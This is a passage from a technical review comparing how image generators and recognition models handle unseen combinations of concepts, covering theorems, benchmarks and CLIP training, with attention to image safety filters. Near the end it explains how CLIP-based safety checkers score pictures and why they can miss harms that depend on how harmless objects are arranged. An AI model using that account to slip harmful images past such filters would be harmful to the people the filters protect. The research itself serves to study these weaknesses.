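$$x_1=z_1^2+z_1-z_2,\qquad x_2=z_2-z_1^2.$$

Each pixel is a function of $z_1$ plus a function of $z_2$, so this generator is additive. Its inverse is

$$z_1=x_1+x_2,\qquad z_2=x_2+(x_1+x_2)^2.$$

The square contains the product $x_1x_2$, so the correct encoder has to multiply pixels together even though the generator never multiplies slots. A rule against multiplying pixels would therefore exclude the correct encoder. The designer can't write a fixed list of allowed products either, because the encoder for a different additive generator would need different ones.

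When a picture has exactly as many pixel values as there are slot numbers, a usable condition on the encoder's derivatives still exists. Real pictures have far more pixel values. Let $d_x$ be the number of pixel values and $d_z$ the total number of slot numbers, and suppose that $d_x\ge d_z^3$. Theorem 3.2 in the paper then says the following. Pick any picture $x_0$, any symmetric matrices $B_1,\dots,B_{d_z}$ and almost any matrix $A$. Some generator in the permitted class draws $x_0$ and has an inverse $g$ with

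$$Dg(x_0)=A,\qquad D^2g_l(x_0)=B_l\quad\text{for }l=1,\dots,d_z.$$

The derivative $Dg$ describes how each recovered number changes with each pixel, and $D^2g_l$ describes how pixels interact in determining the $l$-th number. These derivatives can take almost any values at a single picture, so a designer can't use their values there to tell a correct encoder from an incorrect one. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the proof covers up to 53 slot numbers. Brady and colleagues expect the result to hold more widely, based on counting equations, and their formula would allow up to 548 slot numbers.

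The pictures that a generator can draw form a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, inside the space of all possible arrays of pixels. The condition on the encoder still holds along that surface, but to impose it, a designer would need to know which directions the surface runs in at each picture. Training pictures provide some of this information for the combinations they show, but none exist for unseen combinations. For example, to constrain how an encoder treats penguins in the desert, the designer would need to know what penguins in the desert look like.

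Brady and colleagues also considered building the constraint into the encoder's architecture. They proved that, when the image has as many pixels as the slots have numbers, this fails for any family of encoders that contains the inverse of every additive generator and the sum of any two of its own members. Such a family can approximate every continuous function, so it has no useful bias towards the right one. Ordinary neural networks of a fixed size don't satisfy the condition about sums, so the proof doesn't cover them.

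These theorems show that recognition is harder than generation to constrain with an explicit rule. They don't show that a trained encoder must fail, because ordinary training might favour a correct encoder for reasons nobody has written into a rule. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Animals on unfamiliar backgrounds

Brady and colleagues used photorealistic synthetic pictures, each showing two animals against a background. There were 32 categories of animal, five colours or textures, and ten backgrounds. They split the combinations into seen and unseen in three ways: animals with backgrounds, animals with textures, and animals with other animals. A prediction counted as correct only if both animals and the background were right. They trained two encoder designs on labels. They trained a third without labels, jointly with a decoder that had to reconstruct the pictures.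 All three scored at least 99.8% on seen combinations. Their accuracy on unseen combinations was as follows.

| Unseen combination | Slot Attention, trained on labels | Transformer, trained on labels | Transformer, trained by reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 0.002% | 0.008% | 7.9% |
| Animal and texture | 53.2% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Two animals | 98.0% | 95.9% | 99.9% |

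On backgrounds, even the better of the two encoders trained on labels was right on only two or three of 32,000 pictures, down from nearly 100%. The strict scoring accounts for some of the drop, since an encoder that named both animals correctly but always got the background wrong would score zero.

In the pictures behind the good result for pairs of animals, the animals never overlap. Brady and colleagues point out that the correct encoder has a simpler structure when each pixel depends on only one concept. A syringe next to white powder is closer to this easy case than to a penguin in an unfamiliar landscape. So if a safety filter fails to flag the syringe and powder, it may be more likely to have misjudged the combination than to have failed to identify the two objects.

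Pretraining on a very large collection of images helped a great deal. Encoders that started from a large pretrained vision model, such as DINOv2 or SigLIP2, did well on unseen backgrounds and improved less on textures. The pretraining data may have included many of the "unseen" combinations, or similar ones, so these results show that more data can make up for the missing constraint, but not that the encoder has become more systematic.

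The decoder offered another way to improve recognition, in two versions:

- In search, the encoder makes a first guess at the slots. The decoder draws a picture from that guess, and an optimizer adjusts the slots step by step until the drawing matches the real picture.
- In generative replay, the decoder draws new combinations during training. The program shuffles slots taken from seen pictures, the decoder draws the result, and the encoder learns to recover the slots from the drawing. Since the program chose the slots, it knows the right answer without any human labels.

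With replay, accuracy on unseen animal-background pairs reached 83.4%, compared with 7.9% for the encoder trained by reconstruction alone. Adding search raised it further. Search also helped on textures, but replay wasn't possible there because a single slot held both the animal and its texture, so the program couldn't swap them separately.

After replay, the network that processes the picture is an ordinary encoder that works without the decoder, so a recognition model can handle most of these unseen combinations. It had lacked training examples of them, which a decoder trained on the same real pictures could provide. If a comparison at equal effort lets the classifier's developers use a generator to make training examples, much of the difference in this experiment looks like a matter of training rather than a structural gap. Without a generator, the encoder is at a clear disadvantage with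 the same data.

Search is less practical for a filter that handles many pictures. It takes about 215 milliseconds per step and 750 steps for a batch of 32 pictures, or roughly five seconds per picture. Replay adds no computation after training.

One result weakens the link between the theorem and the experiments. The decoder that reached 83.4% had a penalty that discouraged each pixel from drawing on more than one slot, to approximate the theory's constraint. A more flexible transformer decoder without that penalty still reached 78.5% with replay. In the theory, decoders have an advantage because designers can constrain them explicitly, yet relaxing the constraint lowered the score by only about five points. Brady and colleagues suggest that training may favour suitable decoders by itself. This is encouraging for generative methods, but the theorem doesn't explain it. Some structure seems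 to matter, since a convolutional decoder without slots gained much less from search than the slot-based one.

The experiments also don't measure the gap between generators and classifiers. Every accuracy figure is for recognition, with or without help from a decoder. Brady and colleagues didn't score how often the decoder generated unseen combinations correctly, although replay could hardly have worked if its outputs had been poor.

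The results also depend on the choice of generators and pictures. The theory requires that the slots can be recovered from the picture, which may be impossible when one object hides most of another. Shadows and reflections may also violate its limit on interactions. The experiments use pictures of two animals in simple settings because researchers must know every concept in a picture to make a proper split. The task ends once the model has recovered the concepts, so the experiments don't test judgement.

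### Guarantees for generators

Proofs that a model will handle new combinations go back several years before this comparison, and many of them concern generators. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, considered pictures made in two stages. A separate function renders each component, and a composition function $C$ puts the results together:

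$$f(z)=C(\varphi_1(z_1),\dots,\varphi_K(z_K)).$$

They proved that a model with the same $C$ gets every new combination right if it fits the training pictures and those pictures meet certain conditions. Every value of every component must appear somewhere in training. The combinations must also vary enough to reveal each component fully. If one shape always covers the same part of another, no amount of data will reveal the hidden part.

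Their experiment shows that a generator can fail on new combinations even when it receives the correct concepts as input. They trained networks to draw two simple shapes from a list of the shapes' properties. In training, one shape could vary only while the other stayed in a standard configuration. The score was $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect drawings and 0 for a model that always draws the average picture. An ordinary network scored 0.948 on the kinds of pair in its training set and $-0.500$ on the full range of pairs. A network with the composition function built in dropped only from 0.957 to 0.951. The encoders of Brady and colleagues later failed on new combinations in much the same way as the ordinary network.

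*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) supports the same conclusion. Its theory shows how additive decoders can generate reasonable images of combinations absent from training, and its experiments confirm that additivity is crucial. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) extends such guarantees to recognition, but relies on a decoder trained together with the encoder. The decoder must be additive, and the encoder must correctly recover the slots from the decoder's images of recombined concepts. Generative replay comes from this second requirement.

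Additive and polynomial interactions describe many scenes poorly. In a picture of a peacock eating rice, the beak has to meet the grains, so adding a picture of a peacock to a picture of rice isn't enough. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie et al., 2025) allows more complicated interactions by splitting each concept into smaller ones. A model that has seen a chicken eating rice can learn how a beak picks up rice, and it can learn the peacock's tail from other pictures. The paper's theorem covers a new combination if, for every part of the process that makes the picture, some training example included the range of inputs that part needs. Different parts can rely on different examples. The condition is easier to meet when each part has fewer inputs.

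A generator's training images may never show the syringe and the powder together, but they very likely show other small objects beside other powders, so its task may be much less novel than the list of concepts suggests. The same images may help the classifier identify the objects, but pictures of a spoon beside flour teach it nothing about drugs.

### Guarantees for classifiers

*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest mathematical example of recognition that has guarantees without a trained generator. One of its datasets shows waterbirds and landbirds against water or land. If training includes every combination except waterbirds on land, an ordinary classifier that predicts the combination learns to give the missing one a probability of zero. This is correct for the training data, where that label never occurs, and more training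 pictures of the other three combinations won't change it.

Mahajan and colleagues assume that the probability of a picture $x$, given a bird $y$ and a background $a$, has the form

$$p(x\mid y,a)\propto \exp\bigl(-E_1(x,y)-E_2(x,a)\bigr).$$

Each energy $E$ measures how badly the picture fits one attribute. Write $E(y,a)$ for the total. Then the seen combinations fix the missing one by the same algebra as before:

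$$E(\text{waterbird},\text{land})=E(\text{waterbird},\text{water})+E(\text{landbird},\text{land})-E(\text{landbird},\text{water}).$$

Their method trains a classifier whose scores have this additive form, with one score per attribute value. It then treats all combinations as equally frequent, so that the missing pair no longer has probability zero, and uses the training pictures to compute a correction for that pair. It never trains a generator. Only the energies have to be additive, so the pixels of a picture don't have to be the sum of a bird and a background.

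To test the method, they removed one combination at a time from training, measured accuracy on whichever combination scored worst, and averaged the results. Ordinary training reached 43.0% on the bird pictures, and the new method reached 78.7%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the figures were 39.0% and 81.8%. On NICO++, which has 360 combinations, accuracy rose only from 35.3% to 40.3%. Ordinary training did not use the background labels, which explains part of the difference. The best competing method that used them reached 75.5% on the birds and 67.8% on the faces.

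Under the same theory, if $m$ attributes have $d$ values each and $d is large, a random sample of $2c(md+d\log d)$ combinations is enough to determine all the others with probability above $1-1/c$. For example, six attributes with ten values each make a million combinations. If ten is large enough, a random sample of about 1,660 would determine the rest with probability above 90%.

This result is compatible with that of Brady and colleagues because the two groups make different assumptions about what training reveals. Mahajan and colleagues assume that every combination has at least a tiny probability of producing any possible picture, and that the classifier has learned the exact probabilities for every picture. Such a classifier correctly scores pictures that look like waterbirds on land, even though these would almost never appear in training. Brady and colleagues assume that training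 contains no pictures from the unseen region, so the encoder can be wrong there. A real classifier learns from finite data, which is closer to what Brady and colleagues assume. That may be one reason why the new method also loses accuracy when a combination is missing from training. With every combination included, it scored 89.0% on the faces.

A more practical obstacle for a safety classifier is that the method requires attribute labels for each training picture. A filter trained only on safe and unsafe labels lacks this information. Even with full labels, the method would identify the combination but not determine whether it is safe.

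Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what must be true of a recognition model that handles unseen combinations. They studied models that turn a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers from which a simple linear classifier reads off each concept. They required the classifier to get every combination right after training on only some of them, and to make the same predictions whichever permitted set of combinations it trained on. Under standard training, a model can meet these requirements only if its embedding is a sum of one part per concept, with the directions for different concepts at right angles. The four-corner identity therefore also holds for the embeddings of pictures.

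CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three widely used families of vision model, partly showed this structure, so recognition models can develop some of it through ordinary training, without an explicit constraint. The models with more of it did better on unseen combinations, but this correlation doesn't show that the structure caused the better results. The framework also leaves out relations, such as whether the person is on the cat or the cat is on the person, and CLIP's well-known trouble with word order involves such relations.

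An additive embedding makes separate concepts easy to read, but a linear classifier on top of it can only add up a score for each concept. With just the four pictures of the syringe example, a threshold on the total could flag the pair and pass each object alone. But suppose that A with B and C with D are harmful, while A with D and C with B are harmless. The two harmful totals have the same sum as the two harmless ones, so no threshold can put both harmful pairs above it and both harmless pairs below. To separate them, the classifier needs a nonlinear step that represents pairs, as well as training examples or outside knowledge to determine which pairs are harmful.

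### From cause to effect

Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, proposed a general reason to expect an asymmetry between generation and recognition. The objects in front of a camera cause the picture, and the process that produces the picture stays the same when the mixture of objects changes. Light and lenses work the same way for a penguin in the desert as for one in the snow. Inference from the picture back to the objects can change with the mixture, because it also depends on how common each object is. Kilbertus and colleagues conjectured that models should therefore generalize to new situations more easily when they learn from cause to effect than when they learn in reverse.

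They support this with examples of simple operations whose inverses are not simple. The function $x+\sin x$ is easy to write down, but its inverse can't be written using elementary functions. Adding up some numbers from a list is easy, but finding which numbers from the list add up to a given total is an NP-complete problem, for which no efficient general method is known. These analogies show that an inverse can be harder than the original operation, but they don't establish that this is true of recognizing a picture.

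The remedy they proposed was also to search. With a realistic 3D renderer and a large library of objects, a program could identify a cat by rendering objects from every angle until one matched the picture. If the set of possible causes is finite and includes one that fits, this search will eventually find one. Brady and colleagues use a practical version, with a learned decoder in place of the renderer and an encoder's guess to shorten the search. They present their theorem as a formal justification of the conjecture, and it is one for the class of generators they study. *Concepts, Properties and an Approach for Compositional Generalization* (Li, 2021) contains a looser form of the same observation, that programmers can often write computer graphics by hand but computer vision is hard without machine learning.

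Kilbertus and colleagues add the qualification that recovering a broad property of the cause can be easy even when recovering the full cause is not. For example, reading a handwritten 7 is far easier than working out the brain activity that produced it. Recognition has the advantage in this respect, because a safety classifier needs only a few broad facts about a picture, whereas a generator has to determine every pixel.

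A harm label also doesn't fit the causal story neatly, because harmfulness doesn't cause a picture the way the objects in it do. A reviewer assigns the label after looking at the picture, so predicting the label from the picture goes from cause to effect, and the conjecture gives no reason to expect that step to generalize badly. Text-to-image generation doesn't fit neatly either. People usually write a caption for a picture that already exists, so a generator trained on captions goes from effect to cause, unless one treats the words as standing for the objects in the scene.

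## Experiments on how generators form new combinations

The mathematical guarantees for generators apply to models that a designer has constrained. Most generators in use have no such constraint, and the ordinary network that Wiedemer and colleagues trained drew new pairs of shapes very badly. Experiments can test whether ordinary training can be enough for a generator to form new combinations, and the clearest ones use data so simple that researchers know every combination in it.

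### Training on half of a small grid

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, used pictures of a single shape that was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, giving eight combinations. They trained a diffusion model on 5,000 pictures covering four of them: the large red circle, the large red triangle, the large blue circle and the small red circle. Of the four held-out combinations, three, such as the large blue triangle, differ from some trained combination in only one property, while the small blue triangle differs from every trained combination in at least two.

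Requests were three digits, one per property, so a failure couldn't come from misreading a sentence. To score the drawings, Okawa and colleagues trained three simple classifiers on the generator's own training data, one each for shape, colour and size, and multiplied their probabilities. Like the generator, these classifiers had never seen a small blue triangle. The generator eventually scored high, so the classifiers must also have generalized to the new combination, though these properties were easy to recognize.

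By the fourth pass through the training data, the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes. It still made most things red until about the tenth pass, because red was the majority colour in training. Around the twentieth pass it began to draw blue correctly in combinations one step from the training data, and around the fortieth it suddenly learned to draw the small blue triangle. When Okawa and colleagues added a fourth property, a white or black background, the model again learned combinations closer to the training data first. On celebrity faces, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the properties, the model mostly followed the same order. It learned one held-out combination before the trained ones, which Okawa and colleagues attribute to the gender imbalance in the pictures.

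Models learned to combine concepts more slowly when one of the concepts was rare in the training data. Okawa and colleagues varied the number of large blue circles in training from 0 to 300, and the model learned to change colour once there were about ten. It learned to change shape only once the number of large red triangles passed a threshold. The model needed more examples of the rare concept to generate held-out combinations than to generate trained ones.

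Okawa and colleagues infer from these thresholds that a developer who filters a dangerous concept out of the training data may not have to catch every picture, because the model may not learn the concept from the few that remain. This helps much less with interaction harm, where each concept is harmless and common. Their own model learned to draw the small blue triangle although its training data contained none.

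The choice of training combinations also mattered. In another run, the only small objects in training were blue triangles, and the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training on one extra combination didn't fix this. Depending on the combination, the model either kept making the mistake or forgot things it had already learned.

### Why success on combinations can look sudden

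Okawa and colleagues explain the late jump by the way probabilities multiply. A drawing of a small blue triangle is correct only if its shape, colour and size are all correct. If each succeeds independently with probability 0.5, all three succeed only 12.5% of the time. Steady progress on each attribute therefore looks like a sudden gain in correct drawings, and the effect is stronger when a combination has more attributes.

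| Success on each concept | All of 3 correct | All of 10 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |

They also give a toy model of learning over time. Suppose a model has probability $p$ of learning each ability at each step and never forgets one. The probability that it has learned all $n$ abilities after $t$ steps is

$$P(n)=\bigl(1-(1-p)^t\bigr)^n.$$

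With $p=0.1$, the model needs 7 steps to have at least an even chance of having learned a single ability, 15 steps for all three abilities and 26 for all ten. Learning ten abilities therefore takes less than four times as long as learning one.

Multiplication only partly explains the result for the small blue triangle. The model had mastered shape and size well before colour, so the final jump mostly reflects how late and how quickly it learned to control colour.

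The same arithmetic applies to a classifier that has to identify every concept. Suppose a generator gets 99% of single concepts right and a classifier gets 95%. On combinations of ten concepts, their success rates would be about 90% and 60%. The gap grows from four points to thirty, even though both models do as well on combinations as their success on single concepts predicts. A study that reports a gap on combinations should therefore also report success on single concepts.

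### Combining skills in text

The best-known test for language models is *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), which uses 101 language skills and 100 topics. The skills include metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (arguing from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q"). The test draws $k$ skills and one topic at random, and the model has to write a short passage on the topic that uses all $k$ skills. With three skills and sewing as the topic, for example, the model might have to use a metaphor, a red herring and modus ponens in two sentences. There are about 79 million possible sets of five skills, and pairing each set with each topic gives about 7.9 billion combinations.

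GPT-4, then the strongest model in the test, earned full marks on 94% of the draws with two skills, 68% with three, 52% with four, 36% with five and 29% with six. GPT-3.5 fell from 53% with two skills to 8% with four. These figures count the best of three attempts, and GPT-4 also did the grading. The models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

The argument that GPT-4 had not simply memorized its answers is still useful. Yu and colleagues removed the 17 commonest skills and estimated three upper bounds for a large public collection of training text. On average, a remaining skill appears in at most 1.44% of passages and a topic in at most 0.22%, and the collection has at most 50 billion sentences. If skills occur independently, the expected number of passages that combine five given skills with a given topic is at most

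$$0.0144^5\times 0.0022\times 5\times 10^{10}\approx 0.07.$$

At most about 7% of these combinations appeared in training. On a stricter version of the test, GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of them. Even if it succeeded on every combination it had seen, about two fifths of its successes would be on new ones. With six skills, the expected number of times a combination appears in training falls to 0.001 and the success rate falls to 8%, so nearly all the successes were on new combinations.

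The same formula gives about five passages for four skills and about 23,000 for two. The estimate therefore provides no evidence of novelty below five skills. GPT-4 had probably seen most of the pairs inside each larger set, and it assembled these familiar pairs into larger groups. The independence assumption is also a weak point, because Yu and colleagues checked it only for pairs. If some skills tend to occur together, for example in political speeches, more of the large sets could have appeared in training than estimated.

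Later work controls the last stage of training. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) fine-tuned models on texts with one to three skills and tested them on up to five, including skills left out of fine-tuning. In *Skill Neologisms* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned a special token for each of two forms of argument that it had handled badly. It learned the tokens separately but used both skills together with high accuracy when a prompt contained both tokens. The pairing of tokens was new to the model, but its original training may well have included the two forms of argument together.

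Other studies look at skills that a model must apply in sequence. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) traces much of the difficulty to recognizing what kind of combination the examples show and matching each skill to the right step. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes three bottlenecks: longer chains of steps, switching between skills, and steps that depend on much earlier ones.

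In Yu and colleagues' experience, GPT-4 was better at grading passages that combine a given number of skills than at writing them, which runs against the idea that generation is ahead of classification. This remained an impression, and they call for more study.

### Image generators on compositional benchmarks

GenEval, a set of 553 short prompts about objects, colours, counts of up to four and simple positions, was long the standard test for image generators. It no longer separates good models. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, given expanded prompts, got 96.7% right on the original test when people judged the pictures.

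The automatic score for the same pictures was only 82.1%, because GenEval's grader was outdated. It relies on an object detector trained on older photographs, in which dining tables usually have chairs or people around them, and it can miss a table drawn differently. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that the grader had marked wrong and judged 190 of them correct. A recognition model did fail here on a newer generator's output, but it had stayed fixed while the generators improved, so the failure isn't evidence of a structural gap.

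The replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts of three to ten parts each. A part is an object, attribute, count or relation. The prompts combine parts largely at random, as in a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo. The best model in the human evaluation, Qwen-Image, got 85.3% of the parts right, but it got every part right in only 35.8% of prompts.

The multiplicative account predicts almost exactly this result. If each part succeeded independently 85.3% of the time, the average over prompts with three to ten parts would be 38%. The account fits less well for the longest prompts, where success across four recent models was close to zero but the same calculation gives about 10%. Longer prompts probably contain more of the difficult parts. Qwen-Image, for example, drew the right objects 99% of the time but put them in the right positions only 60% of the time. Success was also low for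 counting and for verbs such as "chasing".

In *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models*, Park and Han (2026) found the same decline in open models that both draw pictures and answer questions about them. As prompts grew from three parts to ten, drawing scores fell almost to zero, but the models' answers about pictures that satisfied the same prompts stayed fairly accurate. Park and Han warn that this isn't a direct comparison. The models answered about one part at a time, and every picture was correct, so they never had to notice that something was missing.

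Park and Han then used the recognition side to train the generation side. The model's attention shows which region of a training picture matches each phrase, and they used those regions to guide the generator. This raised one model's GenEval 2 score from 11.8 to 16.1, compared with 13.0 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. This reverses the roles in the experiments of Brady and colleagues, where a generator supplied the structure that an encoder lacked.

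*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) is the newest and hardest test, with 801 prompts chosen because current models fail them. One prompt requires a compass on a boat with its needle pointing to the setting sun, and another requires 23 dice that add up to 131. The table gives the percentage of pictures that met every requirement, in four of the nine categories and overall.

| System | Quantity and precision | Spatial and 3D | Against common sense | Calculation | All nine categories |
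|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 23.0 | 6.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompt rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.3 | 12.5 | 33.0 | 55.8 | 33.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 17.1 | 11.2 | 27.8 | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.8 | 26.7 | 38.4 | 58.4 | 40.5 |

Rewriting the prompt helps most when the hard part is deciding what to draw. For example, a language model can choose 23 numbers that add up to 131 and put them in the prompt. Rewriting doesn't help with spatial prompts, where the hard part is the drawing. GPT-6 Astra avoids part of that difficulty by writing a program that places each object, although the results look less attractive.

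These low scores show the models' limits, not their usual performance. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) tested Nano Banana Pro on 48 complicated descriptions of real photographs and gave partial credit. The model scored 84.8 out of 100, losing points mainly for miscounts and distorted shapes.

Recognition was also unreliable on the GenOlympiad pictures. On 117 difficult questions, a vision-language model that answered directly agreed with people 68.4% of the time. When it first marked the relevant objects and a program checked the marks, agreement rose to 91.5%. A safety classifier that gives a single verdict on a whole picture works more like the model answering directly.

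### Unusual attributes and blends

Generators fail in a different way when a prompt gives an object an attribute it rarely has. Okawa and colleagues show that Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older generator, could recolour lizards and goldfish but not pandas. When asked for a panda in an unusual colour, it tended to change the background or the lighting instead. The researchers suspect that the model's training images included lizards in many colours but pandas in only one.

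Blends, in which two concepts merge into one object, are even less predictable. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Olearo, Longari and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of merging two prompts in an even older version, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and had 100 people judge the results for 22 pairs. No method was consistently best, and the outcome depended on the order of the prompts and on the random noise at the start. Newer models still have trouble. When Abdoli and colleagues asked FLUX.2 for a car-shaped mailbox, it drew an ordinary mailbox on wheels.

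A better internal description of pictures can help generators combine concepts. *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models* (Lavoie, Noukhovitch and Courville, 2025) encodes each picture as a sequence of up to 512 tokens and trains a generator to produce pictures from such codes. Mixing tokens from a jellyfish with tokens from a mushroom produced coherent creatures with features of both. The generator was trained only on ImageNet, a standard research collection, so it is easier to check whether these blends are new than it would be for a commercial model. However, the pictures are selected examples and don't give a success rate.

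### Reaching held-out combinations without retraining

A generator may have learned more about a held-out combination than its responses to ordinary requests show. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, using coloured digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained on 120 of the 160 combinations and held out the other 40. In a second data set, of celebrity faces, they trained on 51 combinations of attributes and held out 23.

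Their method starts from one picture of a held-out combination and looks for more like it:

1. It adds different amounts of noise to the picture.
2. From each noisy version, it moves towards pictures that the trained model considers more probable, until it reaches a local peak. The peak is a clean, typical picture, which Wang and colleagues call a prototype.
3. It selects a few prototypes that together account for the original picture well.
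4. It merges them pixel by pixel and uses the result to guide the generator.

If prototype $j$ has brightness $m_j$ at some pixel, with variance $\sigma_j^2$ and weight $w_j$, the merged brightness is

$$\mu=\frac{\sum_j w_j m_j/\sigma_j^2}{\sum_j w_j/\sigma_j^2}.$$

A prototype gets more weight at pixels where it fits the original picture better. For example, if two prototypes have equal variances, brightnesses of 200 and 100 at a pixel, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the combined brightness is 190. As an optional last step, Wang and colleagues train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, on 256 pictures generated this way.

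They compared the results with other real pictures of the same held-out combination. The score below combines precision (what share of the generated pictures look like real ones) with recall (how much of the variety in the real pictures the generated ones cover), and 100 is perfect.

| Method | Coloured digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest trained combination | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| The single picture with random variation | 0.0 | 20.2 |
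| Merged prototypes | 63.0 | 15.6 |
| Merged prototypes and adapter | 76.3 | 24.7 |

The digit results are good evidence that the model generalizes beyond the 120 combinations it was trained on. The evidence from faces is weaker. The merged prototypes had 74.5% precision but 9.0% recall, so most of the generated faces looked right, but together they covered little of the variety in real faces.

The method also receives a picture of the combination it has to produce. It therefore shows that a frozen generator can extend a new combination from one example, which is easier than drawing it from a description. A comparison with a classifier should give the classifier the same example.

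### Composition or wide training data

Researchers can verify that a combination is new only when they know the whole training set. In experiments where they do, generators can recombine a few clearly separate properties, such as shape, colour and size, if those properties vary separately in the training data. Commercial models' training data is secret, but it probably includes green bagels and metal flamingos, though probably not a green bagel beside a metal flamingo.

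Benchmark scores can't show how much of a commercial model's success comes from composition, because they mix novelty with difficulty. A model can miscount five cars on a street even though the scene is familiar, while a purple sheep is unusual but may be easy to draw. A better test would compare common and rare combinations with the same structure, such as a brown dog and a purple dog. The panda example suggests that familiarity matters, but it comes from one old model.

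For many harmful pairs, it may matter little in practice whether a generator recombines concepts or has seen thousands of similar pictures. A syringe beside white powder, for example, requires no exact count or difficult spatial relation, so it resembles the simple prompts on which people now judge the best generators correct more than 95% of the time. The generator will usually succeed at such a scene either way, and the size of the gap then depends mainly on how many of these scenes the classifier flags.

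## Experiments on how recognition models handle new combinations

Researchers have tested CLIP and its relatives on combinations more than any other recognition models. These models score how well a picture matches a caption, but the scores often reflect little more than whether the right concepts are present. Much of this problem comes from how developers train the models, and newer models that answer questions about a picture avoid part of it.

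### How CLIP learns to match pictures and captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has two encoders. One turns a picture into an embedding, and the other turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Its training, called contrastive training, repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of $N$ pictures from the web with their $N$ captions. CLIP's batches held about 32,000 pairs.
2. Compute all the embeddings.
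3. Compare every picture with every caption. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings.
4. Adjust both encoders so that each picture is most similar to its own caption, and each caption to its own picture.

If $s_{jk}$ is the similarity of picture $j$ and caption $k$, multiplied by a scaling factor, the probability that the model gives to the right caption is

$$p_j=\frac{e^{s_{jj}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{s_{jk}}},$$

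and training pushes it towards 1.

Suppose a batch of four contains a picture of a horse eating grass, and the other captions describe a pizza, a bus and a beach. A model that detects only "horse" and "grass" might give the right caption a score of 6 and the others 0. The probability of the right caption is then $e^6/(e^6+3)$, or 99.3%, so training on this batch would change the model very little. If the batch also contained "the grass is eating the horse", that caption would score 6 as well, and the probability would drop to 49.8%. Even a large batch of web captions rarely includes one that swaps the roles like this.

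Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, tested whether this shortcut is good enough in practice. They shuffled the words in the captions of two standard photo collections and had CLIP and similar models match each picture to its caption. Most models did only slightly worse than with the original captions. Cutting the pictures into pieces and rearranging the pieces also had little effect.

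### Safety filters built on CLIP

Many image filters start from CLIP's picture embedding, but they use it in different ways:

- Stable Diffusion's safety checker compares the embedding with those of fixed phrases for explicit content, such as "nude", and blocks the picture if a similarity passes a threshold. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) counts 17 phrases and *UnsafeBench* (2024) counts 20.
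- Q16 compares the embedding with a fixed set of safety prompts, which its developers tuned on data about moral values. Researchers still use it to score generated pictures, for instance in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026).
- The MultiHeaded Safety Classifier doesn't use text at all. It has five small classifiers that read the picture's embedding directly, one each for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. Its developers trained it on 800 labelled pictures.

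A filter that loses track of relations can still detect that a syringe and white powder are both present. The loss matters more when harm depends on how the objects are arranged. For example, an image of a lit birthday candle in a classroom and an image of a school on fire both contain a flame and a school.

OpenAI's monitor for ChatGPT Images 2.5 is a reasoning model, so results about CLIP are little evidence of how it behaves. They apply more directly to open filters and to the studies that rely on those filters.

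### ARO and training on hard negatives

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a benchmark of more than 50,000 tests, to measure this weakness. In a relation test, the model chooses between captions for an image, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". An attribute test might pair "the crouched cat and the open door" with "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly in 63% of relation tests and 62% of attribute tests, where guessing gives 50%. Other models did much better on one kind of test than the other. Flava, for example, chose correctly in 73% of attribute tests but only 25% of relation tests, so it usually preferred the caption with the wrong order.

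ARO does not exclude combinations in the models' original training data, so passing it would not show that a model can handle new ones. But a model that fails on scenes as familiar as a horse eating grass is unlikely to handle new combinations.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues addressed this problem by adding the missing captions to each training batch. These were hard negatives, which are false captions that differ only slightly from true ones. A program made one for each true caption by swapping words or phrases, so in a batch of $N$ pictures, each picture had to match its own caption better than $2N-1$ others. The researchers also added similar pictures to each batch. Their model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on relations and 71% on attributes. In a test with four scrambled versions of each caption, the score rose from 46% to 86%.

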